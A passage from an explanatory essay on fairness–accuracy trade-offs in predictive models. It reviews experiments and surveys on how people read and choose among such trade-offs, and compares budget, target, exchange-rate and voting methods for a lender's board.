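In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) ran a controlled experiment on this question with online workers in the United States. They built a set of models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and let people move between them with on-screen controls. One group saw the results as coloured dots sorted into right and wrong predictions, another saw the same numbers in sentences, and a third had no display. Of the 301 participants, 286 passed an attention check.

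| Display | Participants | Correct answers about trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 37% |
| Dots | 93 | 56% |
| Text | 86 | 66% |

Both displays helped, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Even with help, people got many answers wrong. They also couldn't judge their own understanding well, because participants with no display rated it about as highly as those who had one. The lender shouldn't take a board's word that it has understood the report. It could ask a question instead, such as how many more repayers in group A would lose out if the lender moved from the mild model to the moderate one. (The answer is 15.)

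The experiment is a limited guide to design. Only two questions tested understanding of trade-offs, and the comparison group saw no display, so the results don't show whether a curve works better than a table. Yu and colleagues also interviewed six criminal justice experts but didn't test the display on designers or developers working on a real product. The experts all read the display correctly but disagreed about which version they preferred.

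The display may also have lacked a useful reference point. On the curve for race, wrong predictions rose from 1,253 to 1,651 as the disparity fell from 158 to 21. If these counts include all 3,000 defendants in the data, the fairest model was wrong about 55% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some participants who chose the smallest disparity may not have realised this.

Yu and colleagues showed counts instead of rates because counts are easier to explain. They had made the groups equal in size, so the counts could be compared directly. With 200 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, 20 wrongful refusals in each would look equal even though the rates would be 10% and 1%. Counts per 1,000 people in each group avoid this problem.

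Making the trade-off visible also changed how much some people trusted the algorithm. Among those who used a display, 22% came to trust it more and 25% came to trust it less. One participant who lost trust said that researchers could apparently adjust the settings to get almost any result they wanted.

Other research, on public benefits rather than predictive models, suggests that the choice of units could affect decisions. Haeder (2025), in *How Framing of Income Eligibility Guidelines Affect Attitudes Towards Program*, surveyed 4,157 people and described applicants' incomes either in dollars or relative to the federal poverty line. Support for giving people Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, was lower with the poverty-line version. The format did not have this effect for food assistance, so we can't predict from this study how a lender's board would react to percentages. Meier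 (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, reports that people generally judge public programmes intuitively, without working through explicit trade-offs. If board members do the same, the first number they see may matter more than the shape of the curve.

### How much efficiency would the public give up?

The best evidence comes from the advertising budget of GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance. It finds many of its users through search advertising. Advertising to Spanish speakers costs more per application, so on a fixed budget, reaching more of them means fewer applications overall. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella et al., 2023) measured this trade-off with advertising experiments in San Diego County. In one setting, spending the whole daily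 budget on English advertisements brought in 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers, while spending it all on Spanish advertisements brought in 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers.

They then surveyed 1,532 Democrats and Republicans. About 600 saw one of the two trade-offs from the experiments. The rest saw invented ones, some of which made English speakers the more expensive group. Everyone compared six ways of dividing the budget, two at a time. The table gives the estimated share of each party whose first choice was the division with the most applications.

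| Cost of reaching one Spanish speaker | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Same as three English speakers | 26% | 46% |
| Same as six English speakers | 27% | 48% |

A majority in each party would therefore give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers. Doubling the stated loss of applications hardly changed the answers, which may mean that people were responding more to the idea of balance than to the size of the loss. GetCalFresh later changed its advertising so that Spanish speakers made up about 23% of applicants, roughly their share of the county's poor.

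Koenecke and colleagues got the opposite result when they asked people to choose between helping one Spanish speaker and helping three or six English speakers. Most people in both parties chose the larger number. The researchers argue that this question doesn't reflect the real decision, which is how to treat two large groups. The six-to-one version may also have overstated the trade-off, since in the daily figures above, moving the whole budget to Spanish advertisements loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, or about three for one.

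Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a similar preference in a smaller poll of 144 Americans about free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. In the simulation behind the poll, Black residents lived further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The most efficient plan got 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides, while a plan that gave them half the rides got 710 more people there. Only 19% of respondents wanted the most efficient plan.

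Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment were more sharply divided. About 22% chose the model with the smallest racial or gender disparity, 17% chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose a model in between.

None of these results shows how much loss of accuracy is acceptable for a lender. The two surveys with the clearest support for equity are about distributing help, where nobody takes a risk on the recipient. Support may also weaken when people have something to lose. In Koenecke and colleagues' survey, only 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported affirmative action in the workplace. The survey wasn't available in Spanish, and its authors acknowledge that respondents had little incentive to think hard and may have tried to please the researchers.

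### Four ways to choose

The simplest method is a fixed budget. If the lender will give up at most two points of accuracy, it should pick the moderate model. A budget is easy to explain and audit, but it gets used up even when the last part narrows the gap very little. With a budget of six points, the lender would choose the strict model, paying $20,000 to close the first 12 points of the gap and another $40,000 to close the last eight.

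A fixed fairness target has the reverse problem, because it ignores how much accuracy is lost. If the lender adopts the regulators' 80% benchmark for the ratio of approval rates, the mild model passes with 540/660 = 82%. Another lender might lose ten times as much accuracy to meet the same target. A sharp cutoff also gives small differences too much importance. With these numbers of applicants, the 95% interval on the ratio runs from 76% to 88%, so the mild model's true ratio may be below 80%.

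An exchange rate accounts for both the cost and the gap. The lender decides what closing one point of the gap is worth and keeps closing it until the next point would cost more than that. In the example, each point closed costs $1,250 when moving from the unconstrained model to the mild one, $2,500 from mild to moderate, and $5,000 from moderate to strict. A board that values a point at $2,000 should choose the mild model, and one that values it at $3,000 should choose the moderate model.

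Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, defends this method with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Imagine one adviser for each measure of accuracy or fairness, who cares about nothing else. The board has to choose between two models whose results are still uncertain. If every adviser expects the two models to be equally good, Kinney argues, the board should be indifferent as well. Anyone who accepts this must judge models by a weighted sum,

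overall value = constant + Σ weight × utility of each measure,

where a utility expresses how good each level of that measure is.

This condition is stronger than it sounds. Suppose model 1 has a 50% chance of being both accurate and fair and a 50% chance of being neither, while model 2 is certain to be one but not the other, with a 50% chance of each. Each adviser sees a 50% chance of success with either model, so the condition implies that the board should be indifferent. But a cautious board might well prefer model 2 because it can't fail on both counts. Kinney's theorem can accommodate this preference by adding a utility that depends on accuracy and fairness together, but then a single exchange rate no longer describes the board's values.

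Kinney leaves the choice of weights to deliberation, and warns that a measure with a wide range can outweigh the others. If the lender added profit in dollars to accuracy as a fraction, accuracy would have almost no influence. A fixed exchange rate between measures can also miss good options. On a straight trade-off curve like GetCalFresh's, a fixed rate either favours one end or ranks every point equally, but many respondents preferred something in the middle. Their preferences could still fit Kinney's formula if each additional Spanish speaker counted for a little less than the one before. For non-convex curves, *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* recommends minimising the largest weighted shortfall instead of using a weighted sum.

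The last method is to ask people which model they prefer. They don't have to name an exchange rate, but the lender has to decide whom to ask, and the GetCalFresh survey shows that the wording of the question can reverse the answer. Asking in more than one way, and including people the model has refused, would at least show whether the answer depends on the wording or on who is asked. The lender must also leave out any model it could not lawfully use.

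The board then has to combine its members' answers. Yu and colleagues suggest voting rules such as the Borda count, in which each person ranks the models and higher-ranked models earn more points. With four models, first place earns three points and last place earns none. If half the board ranks them from strict to unconstrained and the other half ranks them in reverse, all four models tie. Averaging the board's preferences would instead favor the middle of the curve, which is nobody's first choice.
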